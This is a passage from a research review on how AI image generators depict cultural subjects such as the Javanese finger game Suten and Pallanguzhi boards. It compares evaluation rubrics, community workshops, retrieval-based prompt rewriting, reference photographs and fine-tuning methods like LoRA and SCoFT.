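Under this weighting, a picture rated 1 has less influence on what the program learns than one rated 2.9, even though it is a worse mistake. CULTDIFF-S also needs real photographs for comparison, and its training covers no games or rituals.

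CAIRE deals with rare subjects by looking them up. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRe*, describe how it estimates an image's relevance to any culture that a user names:

1. It compares the image with those in BabelNet, a knowledge database of six million entries, and finds the 20 closest entries.
2. It chooses the entry whose name best fits the image.
3. It gives the matching Wikipedia article to a language or vision model, which rates the image's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5.

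On photographs of 68 rare subjects, the best ordinary vision model had an F1 score of 41. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the right cultures and fewer wrong ones. Looking up the subject raised the score to 69. The language model that achieved this never saw the photograph, so once the search had found the right article, its text was enough to identify the cultures.

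For common subjects such as weddings and breakfasts, looking things up helped much less. CAIRE's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 for real photographs and 0.56 for generated pictures, compared with 0.61 and 0.52 for the same vision model without the lookup. Generated pictures are harder to rate partly because they may show things that don't exist and so have no entry to look up. Yayavaram and colleagues also warn that CAIRE could reinforce stereotypes by giving some cultural elements too much weight.

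CAIRE rates relevance, which is different from correctness. A Pallanguzhi board with plastic beads is still highly relevant to Tamil culture.

In July 2026, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, presented a program that gives a picture a single score, or reward. They took pairs of pictures of the same prompt from CulturalFrames and trained a small vision model to give the one people preferred the higher reward. With $r_c$ as the reward for the preferred picture and $r_r$ for the other, training reduces

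$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the rewards into a number between 0 and 1. A fixed instruction also tells the model to look for unstated cultural details and to penalise stereotypes. Without it, accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points.

| Method | Chose the picture people preferred | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% | 0.21 |
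| VQAScore | 76.8% | 2.82 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.42 (online service) |
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.01 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so CLIPScore was nearly useless here. The new model had the advantage of training on pairs from the same collection as the test, which the other methods didn't. It also helped that Chang and Chen had removed about 9% of the pairs because people's scores were too close. The new model is probably the best of the four at choosing between two pictures when people clearly prefer one. The reward doesn't show whether either picture is correct, or what is wrong with the worse one.

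### The case for "thick" evaluation

All these measures express a picture's faithfulness as a number. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that a number leaves out much of what a picture means to the people it depicts. The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description records that somebody closed one eye, while a thick one explains that they were sharing a joke.

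Qadri and colleagues held workshops with 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who discussed pictures generated from their own prompts. The participants judged five things:

- Incorrectness: whether an object matched the real one. Models couldn't draw Colombo's Lotus Tower properly, which anybody can check against a photograph.
- Missingness: whether something typical was absent. A Sri Lankan participant never saw a post office, a railway station or a beach.
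- Specificity: whether details belonged to the right group or region, such as the style of a saree.
- Coherence: whether everything fitted together, including what people were doing. One picture showed women in jewellery at a press club in Pakistan, where, a participant said, women go to protest.
- Connotation: what the picture suggested. Beards on all the men reminded Pakistani participants of a Western stereotype, even though many Pakistani men do have beards.

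A rubric can easily cover the Lotus Tower. It would have more trouble with the press club, because somebody would have to foresee the mistake or know the place. Connotation is even harder, because a bearded man is correct in one picture and becomes a stereotype only when every man in a set has a beard.

The participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Some Pakistanis wanted more modern scenes, to counter the idea that their country is backward. But one said that officials would prefer clean pictures, while "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement. Discussion could also fill gaps in the participants' knowledge. One described egg contests at Nauroz, a spring festival, in the northern town of Skardu, and another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

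This is a strong argument against letting outsiders set the standard, but a weaker one against using numbers. The Pallanguzhi rubric came from the same sort of discussion, which produced eight criteria that others could check. However, the researchers reached those criteria by leaving out the most disputed points, which Qadri and colleagues most want to preserve.

### Harms that a single picture may not show

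*Back to the Communities* also began with the idea of a checklist. In its first three workshops, 34 people discussed which elements of culture a test should cover, and several warned against a universal test. The researchers kept the list as a guide and developed a method with six steps:

1. Each evaluator writes down who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. The group agrees on the exact prompts.
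3. Evaluators write down what they expect the picture to include and leave out.
4. They generate at least three pictures per prompt.
5. They compare each picture with their expectations.
6. They discuss the results with other people from the same culture.

The third step is especially useful because a convincing picture can influence what people say they remember. The researchers tried the method on 312 pictures for eight countries. The whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries.

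Workshop participants described several harms. A man from Myanmar had tried almost every AI service he could find to make pictures of Rohingya culture, but the faces and objects always came out very different. Others objected to Western defaults. When the group asked for pictures of children, those from sub-Saharan Africa appeared disproportionately in schools, while Western children were often in places like museums. One woman thought the African children looked "regimented" and the pictures resembled ones aid organisations used to distribute. Another participant, however, thought a picture of children in a Congolese village reflected everyday life there.

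No single picture of African children in a classroom is wrong, so every one could pass a rubric that scores pictures individually. A test for this kind of harm has to compare many pictures and count how often African children appear outside classrooms.

Participants also worried that communities supplying photographs and corrections for the tests could lose control over this material, and that developers could profit from it without giving anything back. Some suggested that when a model lacks information, it should return a message saying so instead of a picture. A request for *canjeero*, a Somali flatbread, could then produce that message instead of a picture of Ethiopian injera. They also thought that small communities should be able to refuse to have their culture used in training.

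### Tests that developers can repeat

Developers can reasonably reply that they need to test every new version of a model and can't hold a workshop each time. A general image model also has to serve thousands of communities. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* acknowledges that its own method isn't feasible on that scale, and Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation is hard to scale. Chang and Chen's model could score all 300 pictures from the rubric study in about a minute.

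Workshops are also hard to repeat exactly. One participant in Qadri and colleagues' study expected everyone to have "a more keen eye" the next time, which makes it difficult to compare this year's ratings with last year's. A fixed rubric at least has the same questions for every model.

The cost of community knowledge is easy to overestimate. The four Pallanguzhi participants received 500 rupees each, so payments for the rubric totaled 2,000 rupees, or less than 25 dollars. The researchers' time and contacts surely cost far more, but the rubric can be reused for many later models. Fair pay would also raise the cost; participants in Britain received £75.

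It is probably most practical for people to decide what counts as correct and for machines to do only the checks they have been shown to do correctly. A developer could start with an AI-written rubric and show it to a few people who know the object. If they find little to correct, as with the Kasavu saree, a short review may be enough. If they find a mistake like requiring a screen on a braille notetaker, the developer should hold a workshop.

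The AI judge needs a similar check, criterion by criterion, on pictures that people have already labelled. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this for AI-generated illustrated stories, comparing AI judges with representatives of five African communities. Results for correct and incorrect pictures should be reported separately, because an overall agreement of 78% concealed GPT-4o's failure on good pictures of Pallanguzhi. This evidence suggests that GPT-4o could check whether a cane is white, but that a person should check the shells.

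Developers need more caution when they use a score for training as well as testing. Chang and Chen intend their model to be used in training, though they haven't yet trained an image generator with it. A generator that learns from a score will learn whatever raises it, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives carved motifs higher scores, the generator will add carvings to the boards and the score will go up. To find out whether the pictures had improved, the developer would have to show them to people who play the game.

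## Looking things up: knowledge databases, prompt rewriting and reference photographs

The eight Pallanguzhi criteria can help in making a picture as well as in checking it. A system could look up the cowrie shells and the rows of pits and add them to the prompt, or give the image model a photograph of a real board. Neither method changes the model, so both cost much less than retraining it, and a corrected fact can take effect at once. They work only if somebody has recorded the right details, the system finds them and the model draws them.

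### What knowledge databases contain

A knowledge database is an organised store of facts that a program can look up. Wikipedia is the usual starting point, but its articles are written for people. Its sister project Wikidata stores facts as links between items, such as "filone, country of origin, Italy". A program can follow these links easily, but they rarely describe what a thing looks like.

Heritage institutions also keep records. Countries that join UNESCO's 2003 convention on living heritage agree to inventory the traditions on their territory. Museums catalogue objects, and according to *Knowledge-Aware Artifact Image Synthesis with LLM-Enhanced Prompting and Multi-Source Supervision* (2023), a typical record gives the object's name, period and size, along with an often messy description. For many objects, such text is the only source available. Such a record could describe a Pallanguzhi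 board quite well, but it has no field for what the players do.

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, used Wikidata to build a collection of about 300,000 concepts from eight countries. It belongs to CUBE, a test of how well image models depict different cultures. They built it in four steps:

1. They chose starting categories by hand, such as "dish", "costume" and "type of dance".
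2. A program followed the links from each category to its examples and subtypes, for up to four steps.
3. The program kept every item with a recorded country. Bread has none, so the program went on to particular breads and found filone, which Wikidata lists as Italian.
4. GPT-4 Turbo removed items that didn't belong, and GPT-4 added well-known ones that were missing. This reduced the collection from about 500,000 items to 300,000.

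The collection covers food, landmarks and art, which includes clothing and dance. None of the starting categories is for games. Kannen and colleagues wanted single objects with a clear visual form, so they left out complex scenes and relationships between objects, which make up almost all of Suten. They also warn that Wikidata reflects inequalities in who produces knowledge, and they intend the collection for testing models rather than for training or repairing them.

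### A model entry for Suten

An entry meant to help someone draw a game needs different information. This draft combines the account from Pati with the other common way of playing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Names | Suten, Sut, Gamsit; "elephant, ant, man" in English |
| Purpose | Two players decide who goes first |
| Equipment | None; the players' hands are empty |
| Positions | The players face each other at close range |
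| Telling moment | On the count of three, each player has just put out one hand with a single finger extended |
| Signs | Thumb for elephant, forefinger for man, little finger for ant |
| Variant A (Pati, Central Java) | Closed hands start beside the shoulders; the ant crawls into the elephant's ear |
| Variant B (places still to establish) | Hands start behind the head; the ant runs up the elephant's trunk |
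| Look-alikes | Rock-paper-scissors, with a fist, a flat palm or two fingers; an ordinary thumbs-up; hompimpa, which a group plays |
| Still to record | The exact angle of the thumb; how clothes and yards looked in different decades |
| Photographs wanted | Both hands close up and both players in full, from several places |
| Sources | Oktaviani and Kinasih (2023) for variant A; a named player or a film for variant B |

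The variants have separate rows so that a language model is less likely to mix them into a version that nobody plays. Each variant also has its own source, so a player from another village can correct variant B without changing the record for Pati. The list of details still to be recorded shows where an image model would otherwise use its defaults.

A language model could turn the entry into a prompt such as: "Two children stand face to face in a village yard in Central Java. Each holds out one empty hand. The girl extends only her thumb and the boy only his little finger." The prompt leaves out the game's name and the animals.

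### Culture-TRIP: rewriting a prompt with retrieved facts

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, automated this kind of prompt rewriting for individual cultural terms. Their system works as follows:

1. Retrieval: a program looks up the term in Wikipedia. If it finds too little there, it also searches the web.
2. Rewriting: a language model, Llama 3 70B, works the useful facts into the prompt. It expands one sentence into about three, with a target of roughly 300 characters.
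3. Scoring: the same model grades the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria, which are clarity, background, purpose, visual detail and comparison with a better-known object.
4. Feedback: the model suggests how to raise the low scores, and these suggestions guide the next rewrite.
5. Repetition: the process stops when the total passes 40 out of 50, or after five rounds.

One example is the hangari, a Korean earthenware jar for fermenting food. A draft of the prompt scored 34, with only 4 of those points for comparison. The next draft added a rounded body, a narrow neck, two small handles and a comparison with the Japanese donabe. It scored 44, so the process stopped.

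Describing the object's shape should help an image model, but comparing it to a donabe might not. A donabe is a lidded cooking pot, so its name could lead the model to draw the wrong vessel. The criterion comes from a method for teaching people about unfamiliar cultures. People can use a comparison and still remember that the two objects are different, but image models already tend to replace a local thing with a similar, more famous one.

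Jeong and colleagues tested 25 terms from each of eight countries, using pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2. They asked 66 people who knew the countries to rank four pictures by how well each represented the culture, with 1 as the best.

| Prompt | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 |
| With retrieved facts, not refined | 2.53 |
| Refined for clarity, background and purpose | 2.56 |
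| Refined for all five criteria | 2.18 |

Refining the prompt for clarity, background and purpose did no better on this question than adding the unrefined facts. Results improved when the criteria also included visual detail and a comparison. This makes sense, because an image model can draw a narrow neck but can do little with the fact that a jar has a long history. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the visual detail from that of the comparison.

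The full method beat the original prompt 61% of the time. Jeong and colleagues also counted how often each term appeared in the captions of a large English training collection. The Zwiefacher, a Bavarian folk dance, appeared six times, and Oktoberfest more than 111,000 times. The average improvement score was about 11% higher for the rarer half of the terms than for the more common half.

These results come from an old image model and from only 5 to 12 people per country. The terms include dances but no games. Llama scored only the prompts, not the pictures, so a prompt could get full marks even if the picture left out half of what the prompt described.

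Some automatic rewriting adds atmosphere where facts would be more useful. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* gives examples of how DALL-E 3 expanded short prompts. For Pallanguzhi, it added an atmosphere that "exudes nostalgia and serenity", and for the mridangam, it placed the drum on an ornate cloth in gold and red. Such additions do not describe the playing pieces or the drum's leather straps, and may make the picture more stereotyped.

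### Several agents writing one prompt

In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) divided prompt rewriting among five agents, which are language models with assigned roles. The prompts describe a person from one country at a landmark in another, such as a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge.

A moderator agent gives tasks to three other agents. One describes the clothing of the person's country, one handles age and gender, and one describes the landmark. They question each other for two rounds, for example about whether an outfit suits a young girl. A fifth agent then condenses their answers into at most 77 tokens, the limit of one of the image models.

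In the example, "traditional attire" became an *áo dài*, a long Vietnamese tunic worn over trousers, and the bridge gained orange-red towers and blue water. Across the test, automatic scores for image quality rose from 0.48 to 0.77 with AltDiffusion and from 0.45 to 0.65 with a smaller version of FLUX.1. The match between picture and prompt didn't improve significantly overall.

Two people also checked 300 pictures. With FLUX.1, the landmark was missing from 15 of the 75 pictures made from simple prompts. Only 2 of the 75 made from the agents' prompts had landmark errors, but 38 still had an incorrect background.

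The agents can also add mistakes. In one prompt, they described a Vietnamese girl at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin with long, curly brown hair tied back with a *nón lá*. A *nón lá* is a conical hat, so it can't be used to tie hair back, but Bhalerao and colleagues list this as a detail that the image models missed.

It is also unclear whether five agents are better than one. Bhalerao and colleagues compared the agents' prompts only with very short ones and acknowledged that a single language model might do as well if it wrote an equally detailed prompt. For Suten, a good database entry would probably help more than four extra agents.

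### What rewriting does for a current model

In *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Hu, Bell and Zheng tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen to be extremely hard. One prompt is for a picture of a boat's compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passes under the strict score only if it meets every requirement. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The table gives the percentage of scored pictures that passed.

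| What the prompts test | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All abilities | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Working out something the prompt leaves unstated | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Readable, correct text | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 |

The largest gain comes from having a language model do the reasoning before the image model draws. One prompt is for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A language model can do the arithmetic and list the number on each die, so the image model only has to draw them. It could likewise work out that an ant beats an elephant in the finger game and specify a little finger for the ant and a thumb for the elephant.

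Spatial reasoning didn't improve. The strict score fell by about six points, and a score that gives partial credit barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. With roughly 90 prompts per ability, the fall could be partly chance. Still, the result suggests that even an excellent description of who stands where may not be enough to get the positions right. This would matter more for Ampe than for Suten.

The choice of rewriter made a big difference. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised the overall score only from 14.9 to 15.1. But GenOlympiad isn't a cultural test. Its world-knowledge prompts cover subjects such as flags and time differences, on which language models have plenty of information. A rewriter with no information about a village game couldn't add comparable detail.

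### How a reference photograph steers the picture

Even a good description leaves much of an object's shape unspecified. "A rounded body with a narrow neck" fits thousands of jars, but a photograph of a hangari shows its proportions.

With Stable Diffusion models, developers often use an add-on called IP-Adapter. An image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, and the network uses these alongside the numbers from the prompt each time it removes noise:

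$$\text{output} = \text{Attention}(Q, K_t, V_t) + \lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q, K_p, V_p)$$

Here $Q$ comes from the unfinished picture, $K_t$ and $V_t$ from the text, and $K_p$ and $V_p$ from the photograph. Attention is a calculation that selects the information most relevant to each part of the picture. The setting $\lambda$ controls the photograph's influence. At 0 the photograph has no effect, and at high values the new picture may copy too much of it. Many newer models accept reference photographs without an add-on.

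The main difficulty is finding a suitable photograph. Re-Imagen, a Google system from 2022, retrieved captioned pictures from a collection and used them to draw rare subjects. ImageRAG generates a picture, compares it with the prompt, and looks for photographs of whatever is missing before generating a new picture. FAGER, from 2026, checks proposed facts about a subject against reference images, then turns those facts into a rubric that guides corrections.

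### SAVIER: separating the photographs from the advice

*SAVIER* (November 2026) combines retrieved text, reference photographs and a check of the first generated picture. Its test is especially useful because it measures the effect of the photographs alone.

The researchers wrote 50 prompts, each naming one Vietnamese object, place or custom without describing it. For example, one prompt asks for "a Cham tower" but doesn't mention its red brick. For each prompt, a language model used Wikipedia to draft a list of visible requirements, and a person checked the list. The lists total 150 scored requirements. The system also collected photographs from the web and Wikimedia Commons, filtered them with a vision model and kept the best.

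It then repairs a picture in six steps:

1. An image model draws a first picture from a prompt that Culture-TRIP has expanded.
2. A Curator makes two lists. One contains what the user asked for, and the other contains identifying details of the subject, each with a quotation from Wikipedia. A program discards any detail whose quotation isn't in the retrieved text.
3. An Observer describes the first picture without access to the prompt or the subject's name, so neither can influence the description.
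4. A Refiner compares the description with the two lists and proposes up to three changes. It must phrase them positively, as things to show.
5. The Observer checks the proposals against the picture, and the system drops any that the picture already satisfies.
6. The image model draws a new picture with the same random seed, the revised prompt and one or two photographs.

The Curator, Observer and Refiner are all the same model, Mistral Small 3.1, with different instructions. A separate vision model then judges whether each requirement is met, partly met or not met. If $y_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 accordingly and $w_i$ is the importance of requirement $i$, the score is

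$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so a picture that meets two of three equally important requirements scores 66.7. The table gives the averages.

| Method | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt with photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full SAVIER system | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The full system clearly improved on Culture-TRIP, by 14.0 points with SDXL and 8.3 with FLUX.1. But adding only the photographs produced a larger gain than the full system did with SDXL, and about three-quarters of the full system's gain with FLUX.1. The differences between the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance.

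The three roles may also have made FLUX.1's pictures more relevant to Vietnam. Compared with the photographs-only version, they raised the score on CAIRE, which rates how relevant a picture is to a country, by 0.28 points out of 5. This was the only one of ten comparisons between the two versions in which chance seemed an unlikely explanation, and with that many comparisons, one such result can easily occur by accident.

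Culture-TRIP raised the share of requirements that FLUX.1's pictures met by 14 points. But on CAIRE's scale, the pictures' relevance to Vietnam didn't increase, and their relevance to China rose from 2.54 to 3.08. The comparisons with better-known objects may be one reason, though *SAVIER* doesn't test this.

The result doesn't show that text is useless, because every version with photographs also had an expanded prompt. Somebody also needs to know what a Cham tower looks like to choose the right photograph. But finding two good photographs seems a better use of a developer's limited time than building a team of agents. The agents' three roles took about 80 seconds per picture with SDXL, while drawing the new picture took about 15.

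The evidence is still limited. The researchers used one random seed, two old image models and no human raters. Photographs may also help less with a hand game than with the roof of a communal house.

### Image systems that search the web

SAVIER's photographs came from a collection prepared in advance, but several newer systems search while they work. *ToolArtist* (2026) instructs an agent to look for information and reference pictures, write a visual description, draw the picture, review it and try again until the result is satisfactory. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) allows up to five reference pictures and requires the prompt to link each detail to a particular picture. For Suten, this could mean taking the fingers from one photograph and the yard from another.

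Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, tested how well such searching works. They wrote 500 prompts about things that had been in the news in July 2026, including football kits, watches, film costumes and new buildings. They kept only subjects that are hard to find. If a search returns a set of pictures $R$, and $E$ is the set of pictures that really show the subject, the confusion is

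$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{|R \cap E|}{|R|}$$

and every subject in the test had a confusion of at least 0.5. If a search for "Suten" returned eight pictures and six showed rock-paper-scissors, its confusion would be 0.75.

A vision model scored the finished pictures out of 100, mainly on whether the subject matched a verified photograph. GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4, Nano Banana Pro 26.1 and Nano Banana 2 34.9, all with their built-in web search on.

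Li and colleagues then trained a small search agent, Ranger, to read about a subject before looking for pictures. Ranger checks each picture against those facts, the page it came from and other pictures, then crops out anything that could interfere with image generation. With references from Ranger, Nano Banana Pro scored 58.9, more than twice its score with its own search.

The image model was the same in both cases, so much of the problem must lie in finding and preparing the references. Ranger had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same process as the test, though from earlier months. Even so, it found a correct reference for only 67% of the prompts. The best of the other search agents, which used GPT-6 Astra, found one for 51.5%.

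In 102 cases where Ranger had cropped a photograph, giving the model the crop instead of the whole photograph also raised the subject's score, by 3.8 points with Nano Banana Pro and 6.3 points with an open model. A game would need more careful cropping than a watch, because a crop showing only one hand would leave out the other player.

The test covered new products and events, not traditions. Like them, a little-known game has few photographs and many look-alikes. But a new football kit usually comes with an official announcement and a date, which help an agent reject last season's kit, while Suten has no official launch page. Every subject in the test also had at least one correct photograph online, so the scores don't measure how a system behaves when there is none.

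Better-documented subjects may be easier. *Unify-Agent* (2026) reports a score of 73.2 for its search agent on FactIP, a test of culturally significant concepts and fictional characters. The same agent, with its own image model, scored only 22.5 on Li and colleagues' prompts. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent that succeeds with well-known culture will also succeed with obscure subjects.

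### Where lookup fails

A search for something that has no entry may still return a result. When Jeong and colleagues' system looked up "degchi", a cooking pot, Wikipedia returned an article about akhuni, a fermented soybean product. The system then searched the web and found shops selling brass pots. Llama left out the soybeans, but the final prompt described the degchi as a "traditional Indian cooking pot", although Jeong and colleagues had chosen it as a Pakistani utensil. People use the pot in both countries, so the description isn't exactly false, but it could easily change the kitchen shown around the pot in the picture.

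A safer system would check that the article is about the right thing before using it, perhaps by requiring it to mention the name, the region and the kind of object or activity. If no article passed, the system could ask the user for a description, which would be especially sensible for a game the user has played.

A missing reference photograph is sometimes easier to replace than a missing database entry. Two adults who know Suten could pose the fingers in a kitchen, photograph their hands and give the picture to an image model. The photograph doesn't have to be old or come from Java to show which finger is up. It helps to crop out the kitchen and describe the children and the yard in words, since image models tend to copy whatever else is in a reference. This works less well for clothes or buildings from a particular decade, which nobody can photograph without the originals.

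Wrong sources are harder to detect. Ranger's confidence increases when several pictures agree, which is reasonable for a watch that many journalists have photographed. For a rare custom, the pictures may agree because they all copy the same mistake. An agent should therefore count independent sources instead of pictures, and give more weight to a film of named players than to an illustration on an anonymous website.

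Finally, a system can find the right information and still leave it out of the picture. SAVIER makes a new picture instead of editing the first one, so parts that were correct can change. With FLUX.1, the score for a picture of a *phin*, the small metal filter that drips Vietnamese coffee into a cup, fell from 75 to 25 after the repair because the new picture didn't include the filter. The Cham tower's score rose from 66.7 to 100 with SDXL but fell from the same starting score to 33.3 with FLUX.1.

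The full system worsened the score for 8 of the 50 prompts with SDXL and 10 with FLUX.1. Using the photographs alone worsened it for 7 and 8, so most of the losses probably came from redrawing with a photograph rather than from bad advice. SAVIER always uses the second picture, even when the first is better. A simple improvement would be to let someone who knows the subject choose between the two, since a Vietnamese coffee drinker, for example, would quickly notice that the filter had disappeared.

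## Retraining models on local collections, and who supplies them

A reference photograph helps with one picture, and the next user has to find it again. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small, chosen collection, has a more lasting effect. The Synthetic Memories team used it to keep Maria's gate rusted. But somebody has to supply the collection, and fine-tuning usually takes more work than finding one or two good photographs, which produced most of the improvement in SAVIER's test.

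### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new captioned pictures, which adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a lighter method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, and developers now use it for image models too. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on beside them. If $W_0$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $x$ is the input, the output becomes

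$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights. With $r=4$, $A$ and $B$ together contain only 8,000. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the add-on has no effect until training changes it.

For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues made an add-on of about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A user can swap one add-on for another, or remove it to get the original model back, so in principle every village could have its own.

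### When a model copies its examples

A network trained on a small collection can reduce its error by memorising the pictures. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, found this problem with CCUB, their collection of 150 to 200 captioned pictures for each of five countries: China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. After ordinary fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion could reproduce a training picture when given its caption. Many captions were so specific that the model could treat each as a label for a single picture.

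To discourage this, they had a program write several plainer captions for each picture. They then penalised the model when its noise estimate for the detailed caption differed from its average estimate for the plainer ones. In a test with captions from the collection, the similarity between generated and training pictures fell from 0.591 to 0.550 on one measure, and the variety among pictures from the same caption rose from 0.302 to 0.356. The changes are modest, so the penalty probably reduces copying without eliminating it.

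A copied picture of a children's game could show a recognisable child. A collector could lower that risk by photographing adults or cropping out faces. For Suten, cropping would also make the fingers larger in the picture, as long as both players' hands stayed in view.

### 152 Huayao patterns

The Huayao are a small group within the Yao people of Hunan, in southern China. Huayao women cross-stitch dense patterns on their skirts, usually in white thread on black cloth, with small motifs nested inside larger ones. In early tests reported in *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), AI often mistook these patterns for those of other cultures, such as Japan's.

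They trained a LoRA add-on for SDXL on 152 pictures of the embroidery. Because the patterns are symmetrical, they used only half of each one and later mirrored the generated halves. The training ran on an NVIDIA RTX 3060 Ti, an ordinary gaming graphics card. Ten artisans then rated pictures of a fish, rat, tiger, dragon and snake, made with and without the add-on, apparently on a scale from 0 to 5.

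| Aspect | Without add-on | With add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Small patterns nested inside larger ones | 0.0 | 4.42 |
| Recognisable subject | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| Accurate symbols | Near 0 | 2.20 |

The add-on clearly learned the style, but it did much worse with the symbols, and the animals became slightly harder to recognise. The style is visible throughout every training picture, whereas a particular symbol may appear in only a few, and its meaning isn't visible at all.

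The add-on did better on an automatic measure. Yuan and colleagues split the originals into two halves and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of pictures have more similar features. The distance from the first half was 119.36 for the second half, 119.91 for pictures made with the add-on and 307.38 for pictures made without it. But the add-on had trained on all 152 originals, so a model that only copied them would also have scored well.

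### Training away from the default

Liu and colleagues wanted their model to learn what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Their method, SCoFT, uses the original model's own pictures as bad examples:

1. A program takes a local picture from CCUB and estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera.
2. The original Stable Diffusion draws a picture with the same layout, from a plain caption and a phrase such as "in Korea". This shows the model's default.
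3. The model in training receives a noisy version of the local picture and removes the noise in 20 steps, guided by the detailed caption.
4. Another program turns all three pictures into lists of numbers that represent their visible content, and measures the distances between them.
5. Training moves the new picture closer to the local one and further from the default.

If $d_{\text{local}}$ and $d_{\text{default}}$ are the new picture's distances from the other two, the penalty is

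$$\max(d_{\text{local}} - \lambda\,d_{\text{default}} + m,\ 0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the default picture and $m$ is a safety margin. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $m=0.2$. A picture at a distance of 0.5 from the local example and 0.4 from the default has a penalty of 0.3. If training changes those distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty falls to zero.

In a survey, 51 people with experience of the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best.

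| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 |
| Fine-tuned, with the penalty for copying | 2.56 | 2.66 |
| Also compared with the local picture | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| Also moved away from the default | 1.84 | 1.91 |

Each addition helped, and the last one made a clear difference, but participants from India preferred the third version to the fourth. CLIPScore ranked the four versions in the opposite order, which is another reason not to use it for this purpose.

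SCoFT would probably help less with games. The default picture has the same layout and poses as the local one, so the two differ mainly in things like clothes, faces and buildings. For Suten, both might show a hand in a similar position, and the model would learn little about which finger the players extend. A Suten collection could supply more useful bad examples, such as the same two children playing rock-paper-scissors in the same yard, but nobody seems to have tried this.

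The fine-tuned models also tended to make scenes look more modern. Liu and colleagues welcome this because Stable Diffusion often drew run-down buildings for these countries, but it would be a disadvantage for someone who wants a picture of a 1960s childhood.

### Two much larger collections

Jeong and colleagues object that collecting pictures for methods like SCoFT takes too much time and money. The objection seems stronger for larger projects than for CCUB, whose contributors each supplied 20 to 30 pictures.

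*CRAFT* describes a Russian collection of about 200,000 captioned pictures. The developers chose 17 categories, including literature, holidays, food and trees, and listed about 8,000 things that belong in them. They searched the web for each one in Russian, filtered the results by hand and had people write the captions.

The first captions were generated automatically, but these often left out the names that a model needs to learn. For example, a vision model described a *kokoshnik*, a traditional Russian headdress, as a patterned headpiece in a "historical or fantasy" costume. Correcting an automatic caption took an average of 5.23 minutes, while writing a new one took 4.52. Writing 200,000 captions at that rate would take one person about 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

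The developers fine-tuned Kandinsky 3.1 on 416 graphics processors. Twelve people compared its pictures with those of other models for 120 prompts about Russian culture. Kandinsky 3.1 clearly beat Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney 5.2, SDXL and a model from the Russian company Yandex, and was roughly level with DALL-E 3. But the comparison didn't include Kandinsky 3.1 before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the collection. The collection also caused some errors. Its captions were translated into English for training, which often turned "cosmonaut" into "astronaut", and *CRAFT* attributes pictures of cosmonauts with American flags to this change.

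*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct before-and-after comparison. Fanar is a set of AI models for Arabic users, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. For its image model, the team wrote more than 23,000 search terms and downloaded over two million pictures. A limit on the number of pictures per term kept popular subjects from crowding out rare ones. Filtering left about 480,000 pictures. The report also gives the proportion kept as 37%, which would be at least 740,000 pictures, so the two figures are inconsistent.

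The team enlarged small pictures and used a generative model to extend others into squares, so some of the training pictures have AI-generated edges that could reflect that model's defaults. A language model wrote about ten captions for each picture, and the team trained a LoRA add-on for FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1.

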